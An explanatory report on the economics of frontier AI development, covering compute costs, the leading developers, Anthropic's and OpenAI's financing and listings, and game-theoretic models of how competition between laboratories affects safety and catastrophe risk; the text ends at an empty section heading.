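# Market competition, investment and public control in frontier AI development

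## Who builds frontier AI, what it costs and what market pressure means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building their successors. Current systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can write, program, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, whereas older AI software did one job, such as sorting photographs or recommending films. A few organisations build frontier systems, and nearly all of them are companies that raise money from investors, sell to customers and compete with one another. Some of the people who run them think the technology could do very great harm. So people have long argued about whether these companies can be careful enough, and about what might restrain or replace them. Proposals range from company charters and joint slowdowns to state ownership, public laboratories and international projects.

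### One stock of chips, several uses

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large set of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Developers train it rather than writing its behaviour by hand. They run it over billions or trillions of examples of text, images and sound, and an algorithm adjusts the connections when the output is wrong. This first stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. Further training adapts the model to particular work, such as writing code. The chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity they use are together called compute.

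Compute has two other large uses. Developers test ideas in many smaller experiments before committing to a big training run. They also use compute each time the model answers a customer, which is called inference. Inference has taken more compute since developers began training models to work through a problem in steps before answering.

Developers have to ration their chips because much the same ones can be used for research, training and serving customers. Epoch AI, a research group that measures the inputs to AI development, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between customers and research and training combined. The year before, research and training had taken the larger share. Chips are also scarce. Axios reported in April, in *AI's compute wars* (2026), that the largest cloud companies would spend nearly $700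 billion that year on capacity and that the industry would still fall short of demand. Chip time used to serve paying customers is therefore unavailable to researchers, whether they are working on a stronger model or testing the present one for dangers.

### What a frontier model costs

Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues chart the estimated training cost of selected models from 2012 to 2025 and estimate that costs have grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives the same growth rate. The compute used in a frontier training run has grown faster than its cost, about fivefold a year, because a dollar has bought about 49% more chip performance each year since 2023. These figures are consistent,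 since 3.5 times 1.49 is a little over five.

An earlier Epoch AI study of 45 models found that costs had grown more slowly, by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. Growth may have sped up after that study, or the estimate may depend heavily on the starting year because only a few models reach the frontier each year.

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, cost $490 million to train. If training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, its counterpart one year later would cost about $1.7 billion. Both figures are uncertain. Several leading developers have stopped publishing the size of their models and the length of their training runs, so outsiders have to estimate costs from chip counts, electricity use and press reports.

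A training run is also only the last step in making a model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final runs behind its released models. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data and other research. Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up about 23% and 12% of it, respectively. These estimates are very uncertain and cover only three companies. Still, if the leading company spends most of its money finding out what works, a follower that can learn this from the leader's papers or products may be able to match it for much less, which would make an expensive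 lead hard to keep.

AI companies also pay for staff and for running their models for customers. Epoch AI, using press reports of Anthropic's own projections, breaks down the company's 2025 spending into $4.1 billion on compute for research and training, $2.7 billion on inference and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, about as much as it spent on everything in 2025. Its compute bill for all of 2023 was $433 million. Data centres have to be built before anyone can rent the chips in them, and one that draws a gigawatt, roughly the electricity used by a million American homes, costs about $38 billion up front.

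### From universities to companies

These costs explain most of the move out of the universities, though it began well before they were so large. Companies built about one in ten of the largest AI models in 2010 and nearly all of them by 2021. They had data that universities could not collect, because hundreds of millions of people used their products every day. They also had the graphics processors that AI runs on. On Canada's national research computing platform, academic demand for these chips grew 25-fold from 2013, while the platform could supply only about a fifth of what researchers asked for. The share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who went into industry also rose, from about 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020.

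Economists at the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute say that few academic institutions can afford the field's fixed costs, and that academic salaries have stayed flat while outside offers have risen. Public money did not fill the gap. In 2021, US non-defence agencies allocated $1.5 billion to AI, while companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion. Even OpenAI, which began as a charity, took on investors to pay for compute and staff.

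In 2025 industry produced 87 of the 95 notable new models (91.6%) listed in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Universities produced one on their own and five jointly with companies. Epoch AI's staff judge which models are notable, looking for those that advance the state of the art, have historical importance or attract many citations. Many models on the list are well short of the frontier, and companies' share of frontier models is probably higher still.

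### The developers at the end of 2026

Five American developers had the most compute at the end of 2025 among those with available estimates. The figures below are Epoch AI's estimates, in millions of Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, with the 90% range in brackets. The ranges overlap so much that the order of the top three is uncertain.

| Developer | Type, December 2026 | Source of its chips | Compute, end of 2025 |
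|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Charity-controlled company with private investors, unlisted | Rents nearly all | 1.7 (1.3–2.2) |
| Google DeepMind | Division of a listed company, Alphabet | Parent's own | 1.6 (1.0–2.5) |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation, newly listed | Rents nearly all | 1.2 (0.8–1.7) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Division of a listed company, Meta | Mostly parent's own | 1.0 (0.6–1.6) |
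| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Division of a listed company, SpaceX | Mostly parent's own | 0.6 (0.55–0.7) |

SpaceX went public in June 2026 and Anthropic in November, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027 and is still raising money privately, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

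These companies also supply one another. Anthropic rents chips from Google, and in 2026 it agreed to rent one entire data centre and part of another from Musk's company for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The same analysis suggests that the five companies together used less than half of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. The rest probably went to smaller language-model developers and to other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

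The other large group of developers is in China. Alibaba is a listed company, as MiniMax and Z.ai have been since January. Moonshot grew on venture capital, and a hedge fund started DeepSeek. According to Epoch AI's figures, the six leading Chinese firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. The Chinese firms matter here mainly because they follow closely behind and because American statutes do not bind them in China. Europe's best-known developer is Mistral, a French company that also grew on venture capital. A few public laboratories also build general-purpose models, but none of these models is at the frontier.

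### Market pressure, and the costs it leaves out

Market pressure on an AI developer comes from investors who expect returns, rivals who may overtake it, and customers it must win. These pressures reinforce each other. A company that falls behind loses customers, which makes it less attractive to investors and leaves it with less money for the compute its next model needs. Epoch AI points out that models small enough to run on a personal computer catch up with the frontier in under a year, so a company that stopped improving its model would soon have little to sell that people couldn't get for free.

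This kind of pressure is ordinary in business and often does good, because it makes products better and cheaper. With AI, the worry is harm to people who are neither buyers nor sellers. Economists call this an externality, meaning a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the person making the decision, who therefore doesn't take it into account.

In a hypothetical example, a developer could release a model today or spend a month on further safety tests. The tests would cut the chance of a serious failure, such as a wave of break-ins to hospital networks, from 2% to 1%. Such a failure would do $20 billion of damage, of which the developer would bear $1 billion through lawsuits and lost business. Waiting would cost the developer $150 million in profit, of which $50 million would come from starting sales later and $100 million from losing some customers permanently to a rival.

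The tests are worth 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million, to the developer. Waiting would cost it about $150 million, so it releases today. For everyone taken together, the tests are worth 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million, and waiting costs about $50 million, because the other $100 million only moves from one company to another. The month of testing is therefore worth having, but the developer has no financial reason to pay for it. The externality is the $190 million of expected harm to other people that the tests would have prevented.

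Now suppose a common rule, a limit that binds every developer at once, made them all wait the month. The rival would gain nothing, and the cost to the developer would fall from $150 million to $50 million. That is still five times what the tests are worth to the developer, so without the rule it would not wait even if it had no rivals. In this example, rivalry worsens an externality that would exist anyway. For the developer to wait voluntarily, the law would have to make it liable for $15 billion of the damage if it has rivals, or $5 billion if it has none.

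But society does better with the early release if users would gain more than $150 million from having the model a month sooner, perhaps because it helps doctors or engineers. That benefit is also an externality.

Bengio and colleagues describe the same problem in qualitative terms. They write that harms from AI are often spread thinly, slow to appear or hard to trace, which may weaken the incentive to prevent them. They add that a firm holding a model back for more testing may lose ground to a less careful one. If each developer becomes less careful because its rivals might, the result is a race to the bottom. Some people in the industry instead expect a race to the top, in which developers adopt a rival's good practices because recruits and customers prefer them.

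### What "independent of the market" can mean

People who want AI development free of the market can mean that a developer should need no private capital, have no rivals, or need no sales. These goals are separate in practice, and a measure that achieves one may do nothing for the others.

Apertus, a Swiss language model, needed no private capital. Research funders, universities and supercomputing centres built it on existing public machines. Schneier on Security's *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* calls it the best example of AI made for the public interest. Apertus still has many rivals, because Chinese companies also give away efficient models, which users can choose instead. It does not depend on sales revenue, but a public owner could easily require a model to do so, just as many state railways and postal services have to cover their costs from customers.

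Every AI developer has rivals, so the closest example of a company without them is further up the supply chain. Stanford HAI notes that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. TSMC has hardly any competition for that work, but it is still a listed company that has to satisfy shareholders and depends entirely on sales.

A laboratory can go years without sales while depending entirely on private capital, as DeepMind did. In 2019, when DeepMind was best known for its Go-playing programs and had no public product for sale, its owner, Alphabet, spent about $1.5 billion on it. DeepMind already had rivals, including OpenAI. The arrangement lasted as long as Alphabet was willing to fund research without a product, and Google now sells the models that DeepMind builds.

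Most proposals for public control would remove only some of these pressures. Nationalisation, in which the state takes ownership of a private company or a controlling part of it, replaces the investors, but foreign rivals remain and the company may still have to sell its products. A public option is a publicly funded developer or service that operates beside private ones, so it has rivals by design. Non-market control in the strict sense means control by a state, a charity or a treaty organisation that depends on neither sales nor investors' returns, but two such bodies can still race each other. A ministry also faces the same trade-off over safety tests as a company if the officials who choose the release date answer for the delay and others bear the damage.

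## How investment creates a need for revenue

A data centre takes a year or two to build, so a developer has to commit to buying compute long before it knows how many customers it will have. It pays with investors' money and future revenue. Investors provide the money because they expect sales to grow, so the developer has to ship products that people will buy. To keep those customers it needs a better model, which means buying more compute.

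### The financing loop

In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's chief executive explained why a developer can't easily leave this loop. If a company used all its compute for training, it would have no revenue, so it couldn't raise money or sign for the next year's chips. If it only served its existing model, it would fall behind and lose its customers, so every developer splits its compute between the two.

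In an example from Amodei, a company pays $100 billion a year for compute, using half to serve customers and half for training. Customers pay it $150 billion, leaving a profit of $50 billion, but only if the company correctly predicted demand when it signed the compute contract. If demand is lower than predicted, the company loses money and has spare chips for research, while higher demand increases its profit and leaves its researchers with fewer chips.

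A developer can also lose money while each of its models makes a profit. Suppose, as Amodei did, that a model cost $1 billion to train last year. This year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it makes $2 billion over its life. But the company also spends $10 billion this year to train the successor, so it loses $7 billion for the year. Investors cover the loss because they expect the successor to earn far more than $10 billion. Amodei expects the losses to end when training budgets stop multiplying, as they eventually must.

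Anthropic's accounts became public in October 2026 with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026. It spent $2.4 billion on running its models for customers and about four times as much, $9.7 billion, on compute and infrastructure for developing future models.

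Anthropic has promised cloud companies at least $475 billion in future purchases, and up to $750 billion including chip leases. It must pay much of this even if its customers use little. In June 2026, its customers were contracted to pay it only about $10.8 billion more, roughly 2% of what it had promised the cloud companies. About 80% of its revenue comes from businesses that pay by use, and many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice.

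To meet these commitments, Anthropic wrote, "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." It now offers discounts to businesses that sign for several years with a fixed minimum, which shifts some of the risk to them. It also conceded in the filing that its investments "may seem irresponsibly large at first glance" (Collins, 2026, *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history*).

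### The growth behind a $965 billion price

In May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion. The company put its annualised revenue at $47 billion, so the valuation was 20.5 times revenue, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Annualised revenue is a recent month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a full year. Because Anthropic is growing so fast, this figure is far higher than its revenue in any year so far. Its revenue for the whole of 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026).

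A few assumptions are enough to estimate how much growth the buyers needed. If they want a return of 15% a year for four years, the company must be worth about $1.69 trillion in 2030. If by then it has matured, keeps 20 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, and trades at 25 times its annual profit, it would need a profit of about $68 billion and revenue of about $338 billion. That is seven times the May figure, or growth of 64% a year for four years.

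PitchBook (2026), which collects data on private companies, similarly estimated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify the $965 billion price, or growth of about 65% to 76% a year. Anthropic would also need a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers) of 40% to 50%. PitchBook thought the company would be worth 70% to 81% less if the margin fell below 35%.

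These growth rates are far below the twelvefold growth in Anthropic's revenue in 2025, so the price may turn out to be reasonable. But growth of 40% a year, which would please most companies, would disappoint these investors. Anthropic's revenue would reach about $181 billion in 2030, and on the same assumptions about profit, the company would be worth about $900 billion. That is less than the valuation at which they invested four years earlier, even though sales would have almost quadrupled.

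### When growth comes a year late

Being unable to pay its bills is a bigger problem for a company than disappointing its investors. Suppose a hypothetical company also starts with revenue of $47 billion, and its managers forecast growth of 70% a year. They sign contracts to spend 60% of forecast revenue on compute in each of the next three years. Other costs, mostly staff, are 15% of actual revenue. If the forecast holds, the company keeps a quarter of its revenue, or about $112 billion over three years.

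Now suppose revenue stands still for a year and then grows exactly as the managers expected. All figures are in billions of dollars.

| Year | Forecast revenue | Compute bill | Revenue a year late | Other costs | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.9 | 47.9 | 47.0 | 7.1 | −8.0 |
| 2 | 135.8 | 81.5 | 79.9 | 12.0 | −13.6 |
| 3 | 230.9 | 138.5 | 135.8 | 20.4 | −23.1 |

The company loses about $45 billion over the three years, even though its revenue grows by 70% in both the second and third years. The managers could rent their spare chips to someone else, but if demand for AI is weak everywhere, other developers will have spare chips too. They could raise more money, probably at a lower valuation. Or they could try to cover the losses with more sales, by releasing products sooner and moving researchers onto work that customers will pay for.

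Amodei gave Patel a starker example, because it assumed revenue would grow tenfold a year. Anthropic began 2026 with annualised revenue of about $10 billion. At that rate, which matched the trend of earlier years, revenue would reach $1 trillion in two years, and a company that trusted the trend would commit to buying $1 trillion of compute a year. If revenue then came to only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". Growth of five times a year instead of ten would also ruin the company.

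Amodei said that Anthropic had therefore bought less than the trend implied and accepted that it might have to turn some customers away. He also thought that some competitors hadn't done the calculations. Anthropic's commitments have since become public and total $475 billion, compared with the little over $180 billion that AllMind could add up from the company's announcements in early September. The contracts run over several years, so Anthropic has not necessarily abandoned the caution Amodei described. Still, the total is about seven years of its revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026.

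### Suppliers and employees as shareholders

Some of the companies that sell compute to developers also invest in them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) reports that Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Amazon has an option to invest up to $5 billion more. It has also offered Anthropic a line of credit that opens in stages as Amazon delivers compute and expires thirty months after the listing. Anthropic has promised to buy at least $389.9 billion in total from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI.

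In a simplified deal, a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all renting the cloud company's chips. If supplying the chips costs $6 billion, the cloud company has in effect bought $10 billion of shares for $6 billion, and it can report $10 billion of sales. The developer also benefits, because it gets compute without having to find the cash elsewhere.

A cloud company's sales to a developer it has invested in are little evidence that anyone outside the deal wants AI at that price. If the developer fails, the cloud company loses both a customer and an investment. The developer has received its money in a form that is hard to save for a bad year. A supplier may well be a more patient shareholder than a fund, since it earns something from the chips while it waits, but it also has more reason to want the developer to use more of them. Anthropic's partners mostly hold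 shares without votes, so they press their interests mainly through contracts.

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, reported on 17 November 2026 that its quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion. About 93% came from data centres. That was nearly seven times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Nvidia has many other customers, and much of their AI work earns money through advertising or other products. But a large part of this hardware will pay for itself only if people buy far more AI than they do today.

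Employees also have a stake in growth, because developers pay them partly in shares. Dina (2026) reported in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* that when Anthropic listed in November, staff could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day. At that day's closing price of about $97, an engineer with 10,000 shares could sell 1,000 for about $97,000. Every $10 change in the price would then change the value of her remaining 9,000 shares by $90,000. If a decision to hold back a product lowered the price, she might lose the equivalent of a year's pay.

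An employee who owns shares may still care more about the dangers than the money, and one who has already sold some can better afford to object or resign. Share-based pay affects managers more predictably. When the share price falls, the company's pay offers are worth less, and managers must either find more cash or lose people to rivals whose shares are rising.

### Why a lead loses value quickly

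AI developers have little time to earn back the cost of a model, so a period of slow sales hurts them more than it would a developer with years to do so. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of ability, has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs a dollar today will cost about eight cents in a year. If a company keeps charging last year's price for last year's abilities, a rival will soon offer them for a fraction of that price.

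Some of those rivals, particularly Chinese developers, release open-weight models, whose weights (the trained connections) anyone can download for free and run. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) points out that large open-weight models run on private servers and small ones on a laptop or phone, and questions whether the leading companies' spending on data centres can ever pay off. Any hosting firm can offer an open-weight model for little more than the cost of chips and electricity. The owner of a closed model can charge a premium only for what the free models can't do, or can't do as conveniently.

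So far, customers have kept paying the premium. Anthropic's customers paid $16.28 billion in half a year for a service that cost $2.4 billion to run, even though free alternatives were available. Amodei expects AI to resemble cloud computing, where entry costs so much that three or four companies share the market and earn moderate profits. He argued that models also differ more than cloud services do, because each is good at different things. Patel replied that the profits last only while a company has one of the best models, and suggested that without a successor to that model they would be gone in about two months.

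Anthropic's recent experience gives Patel's side some support. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put the company ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, largely because of its early focus on businesses, but warned that the lead might not last. Anthropic's revenue grew about 140% from the first quarter to the second, to $11.5 billion, then about 45% in the third, to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown largely to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals', but notes that some people blame the summer. One quarter of data isn't enough to separate the two explanations. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as a plan to have AI take over AI research and a warning that Anthropic would otherwise lose to its competitors.

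### Two companies and the stock market

Anthropic and OpenAI both prepared to go public in the middle of 2026. Anthropic submitted a draft filing to the American securities regulator on 1 June and announced it the same day (Anthropic, 2026). A week later OpenAI disclosed that it had submitted one too, but said it might wait because some of the things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company" (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, 2026).

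In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing that year. He told Fortune that "given everything happening with safety", this would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", and that the company felt no pressure to do so. He said OpenAI had to be able to make decisions that weren't obviously in its shareholders' interest. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) also mentions a more ordinary reason. The New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards a delay after SpaceX's shares jumped and then fell. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reported that in August the finance chief had told staff to expect a listing in 2027, or sooner if growth held up. OpenAI's losses were widening, and Anthropic had overtaken it on revenue. Altman's concern about safety may be sincere, but OpenAI was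 already inclined to wait before he cited it.

Anthropic went ahead with its IPO. It sold shares at $83 each, above the range it had expected, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (Ortutay, 2026). Trading began on 19 November, and the sale raised a record $81.3 billion, CBS News reported. The shares closed 17% higher on a day when American stock indexes were at seven-month lows, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026).

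This success raised the revenue that investors expect from Anthropic. Between May and the third quarter, its annualised revenue rose by about 43%, to $67 billion, but its valuation rose by 55%. The new shareholders paid about 22 times revenue, a slightly higher multiple than investors paid in May, on a larger revenue base. They will also see quarterly results and a daily share price.

### How far patient capital helps

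A developer can survive a bad year without rushing if its investors supply enough money and don't ask for it back soon. DeepMind worked this way for years with Alphabet's money. Anthropic is also in a strong position. Mowshowitz calculates from the filing that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand before the listing. In the first half of 2026, it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent. Its accounts show a loss of more than $80 billion, but this was a non-cash loss on notes whose recorded cost rose with the company's value.

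With $131 billion, the hypothetical company in the table could cover its three-year shortfall almost three times over. So a developer that has raised this much and made moderate commitments could survive a one-year delay. A stock market listing can also help, because shareholders who lose patience can sell their shares but can't ask the company for their money back. At Anthropic they can't easily replace the managers either, since the founders hold just over half of the votes on most matters.

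The supply of money for AI companies can shrink quickly, as OpenAI found in the autumn. In September, the company sought $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) reported that by the end of October it had cut its target to about $20 billion because some investors had reduced their commitments during a fall in AI shares. It had secured about $11 billion, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (HedgeCo.Net, 2026), and planned to approach wealthy families for more. EconoTimes reported that the target valuation had also fallen, to $1.25 trillion. This was still nearly 50% above June's $852 billion, so OpenAI could still raise large sums, but even as a private company it was exposed to changes in investor sentiment.

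Investors in these companies have been more willing to wait for profit than for growth, because at 20 times revenue they are paying mostly for future sales. Companies with plenty of money also tend to make larger commitments. Anthropic's $131 billion covers little more than a quarter of what it has promised the cloud companies, and Mowshowitz expects it to need still more compute. When Amodei asked whether $1 trillion of compute a year would be much more useful than $300 billion, Patel answered that it would if a competitor were buying $1 trillion. In June, Google was already planning to raise $80 billion for its own expansion. A developer with a large reserve could wait, but rivals with reserves of their own can meanwhile buy the next generation of chips.

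## How competition rewards speed

Even a developer with enough money to wait may hurry if a delay would help a rival. Economists and others have studied this problem with formal models, using them to find a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no developer could do better by changing only its own choice. In most of these models, rivalry speeds up development, but they differ on how much it does so and on what would make the race stop.

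### A race with a single winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a safety level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster.

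A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, there are two teams with full enmity (e = 1) and µ = 1, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If both start at the same safety level, s, each wins half the time. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains 0.01 × s × e. But it would have won half of the races anyway, and in those it has added 0.01 to the chance of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. Each team therefore benefits from cutting safety as long as s × e is more than 0.5. With full enmity, both end up at a safety level of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster.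 Each team's expected payoff is then 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had kept to full safety.

For n teams, the same reasoning gives a safety level of µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1. With five teams, safety falls to 0.2, and four races in five end in disaster. With two teams and half the enmity, it rises to 1, and the danger disappears. A larger µ also raises safety, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

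If both teams know each other's capability, the team that is behind can still win by setting its safety level below the leader's by slightly more than the capability gap. Its chance of success is then about s minus the gap, where s is the leader's safety level, while letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The challenger gains nothing when these values are equal, which happens when s is the gap divided by e. With full enmity and a gap of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and causes a disaster 80% of the time. Averaged over all possible gaps, the chance of disaster is 67%, compared with 50% when the teams know nothing.

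The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following chances of disaster.

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row of the table, the risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Adding teams usually increases the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely beats many competitors.

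Enmity is probably the easiest of these quantities to change. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to firms that promise to share very large profits. A company has less reason to fear losing if it would get part of a rival's profits.

The result about information depends heavily on each team deciding only once. A team can't see a rival slow down and then slow down too, so knowing its rival's position only helps it judge how far it has to cut safety to win. In models where developers can respond to each other, the result is nearly the opposite.

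### Three laboratories and eighteen months

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds dates and chips, which are absent from *Racing to the Precipice*. Its model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. During this period, each of three laboratories puts 5% of its compute into safety research, chooses a fixed share for capability research and uses the rest to serve customers. At full speed, the capability research share is 50% and the period lasts 18 months.

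Each laboratory's compute doubles every six months whatever it does. Quadrupling the compute used for research only doubles the pace of progress, but better models also make research more productive. From these assumptions Gan derived a formula for the length of the period, T, in months. If x is the research share in percent, then

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

If a laboratory cuts research from 50% to 25% of its compute, the square root is 1.414 and the last bracket is 1.828. The right-hand side is then 3.586, so T is 22.1 months. Halving research therefore delays arrival by only about four months, because the laboratory's stock of chips keeps growing. To extend T to 69 months, the laboratory would have to cut research to 0.06% of its compute.

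Gan's equation for danger has a part for the model a laboratory already has and a part for the step it is taking:

hazard per month = (danger of the present model + danger per step × speed) × e^(−S)

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718, and S is the stock of safety knowledge, which grows by 0.086 a month. Over a year S rises by about 1.03, which cuts the hazard at any given level of capability to 36% of what it would otherwise have been. A slower laboratory therefore knows more about safety at each level, but it spends more months exposed to the danger at that level. If safety research produced no knowledge, slowing down would only lengthen the exposure, and in Gan's model neither the laboratories nor a regulator would choose to slow down.

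The monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is 1.39, so the probability is 75%.

A catastrophe at any of the three laboratories destroys all three. If no catastrophe occurs, each keeps a business of equal value, and one also wins a prize worth three times that amount. Arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning the prize. A laboratory that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three are level.

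Suppose all three laboratories are putting 50% of their compute into research, and one considers taking a month longer. The delay would lower cumulative hazard by about 0.0275, which would raise the laboratory's expected payoff by about 2.75% because it would be more likely to survive. But getting its money a month later would lower that payoff by 0.25%, and its worse odds of winning the prize would lower it by another 2.5%. These losses cancel the gain, so the laboratory doesn't slow down.

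If a common rule makes all three take the extra month, cumulative hazard falls by about 0.083. Their odds of winning don't change, so each loses only 0.25% by waiting. Together, they would therefore keep slowing until the benefit of another month fell to 0.25% or less.

| Case | Research share | Length of period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
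| Three laboratories, speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four laboratories racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The race is more dangerous than the common rule because of two forces, the contest for the prize and an externality. The externality arises because a laboratory that speeds up endangers three businesses but counts only the danger to its own. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement a common rule would bring. Gan also removed the externality first, by making each laboratory count all the danger its own research adds. The chance then falls to 33%, and removing the contest accounts for only the remaining 39% of the improvement.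 The order matters so much because the forces multiply each other. A laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates will accept three times as much danger for the same chance at the prize.

### One laboratory's restraint

If one of three laboratories cuts its research to 0.06% and the other two are free to respond, they slow only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three. A milder limit achieves a similar share of its full effect. If one laboratory cuts to 10% on its own, the chance falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do.

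Rivals may not slow down when one laboratory does. In Gan's model, their response to a small slowdown depends on the size of the prize relative to the business each laboratory keeps whether or not it wins. They slow down a little if the prize is relatively large and speed up if it is relatively small. Gan's baseline falls exactly between these cases, so rivals don't respond to a small slowdown by one laboratory.

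A voluntary promise by all three laboratories to go slowly would not hold for long either. At the slow pace, another month of delay would bring little further benefit, so each laboratory would gain by breaking the promise and taking the lead. Gan also found that laboratories free to set their own speed would partly offset extra safety work by doing more research. If every laboratory had to put 25% of its compute into safety instead of 5%, they would raise their research share to the maximum of 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. Under a common rule with the same safety share, it would be 4%. Gan therefore expects little slowing from the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

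The model contains one way to slow down without imposing a limit, which is for every laboratory to publish each capability finding immediately. They would all work from the same frontier and none could get ahead, so speed would no longer help a laboratory win the prize. Each laboratory's research would also advance everyone's AI, so it would have to weigh the whole shared danger against its own impatience. Gan shows that the laboratories would then choose the same pace as under a common rule.

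This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, for whom teams take the greatest risks when they are level and know it. But those teams can break the tie by cutting safety, while under full publication nobody can break it. Partial publication is dangerous because laboratories that withhold only their last few findings would be nearly level and still have a prize to win. Gan points out that real releases come late, that laboratories keep some research private and that foreign rivals can read whatever they publish. A laboratory would also gain the most if it secretly stopped publishing while all the others continued. The model includes only the risk of losing control of AI, but open publication would also help people who want to misuse it.

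### What Gan's numbers rest on

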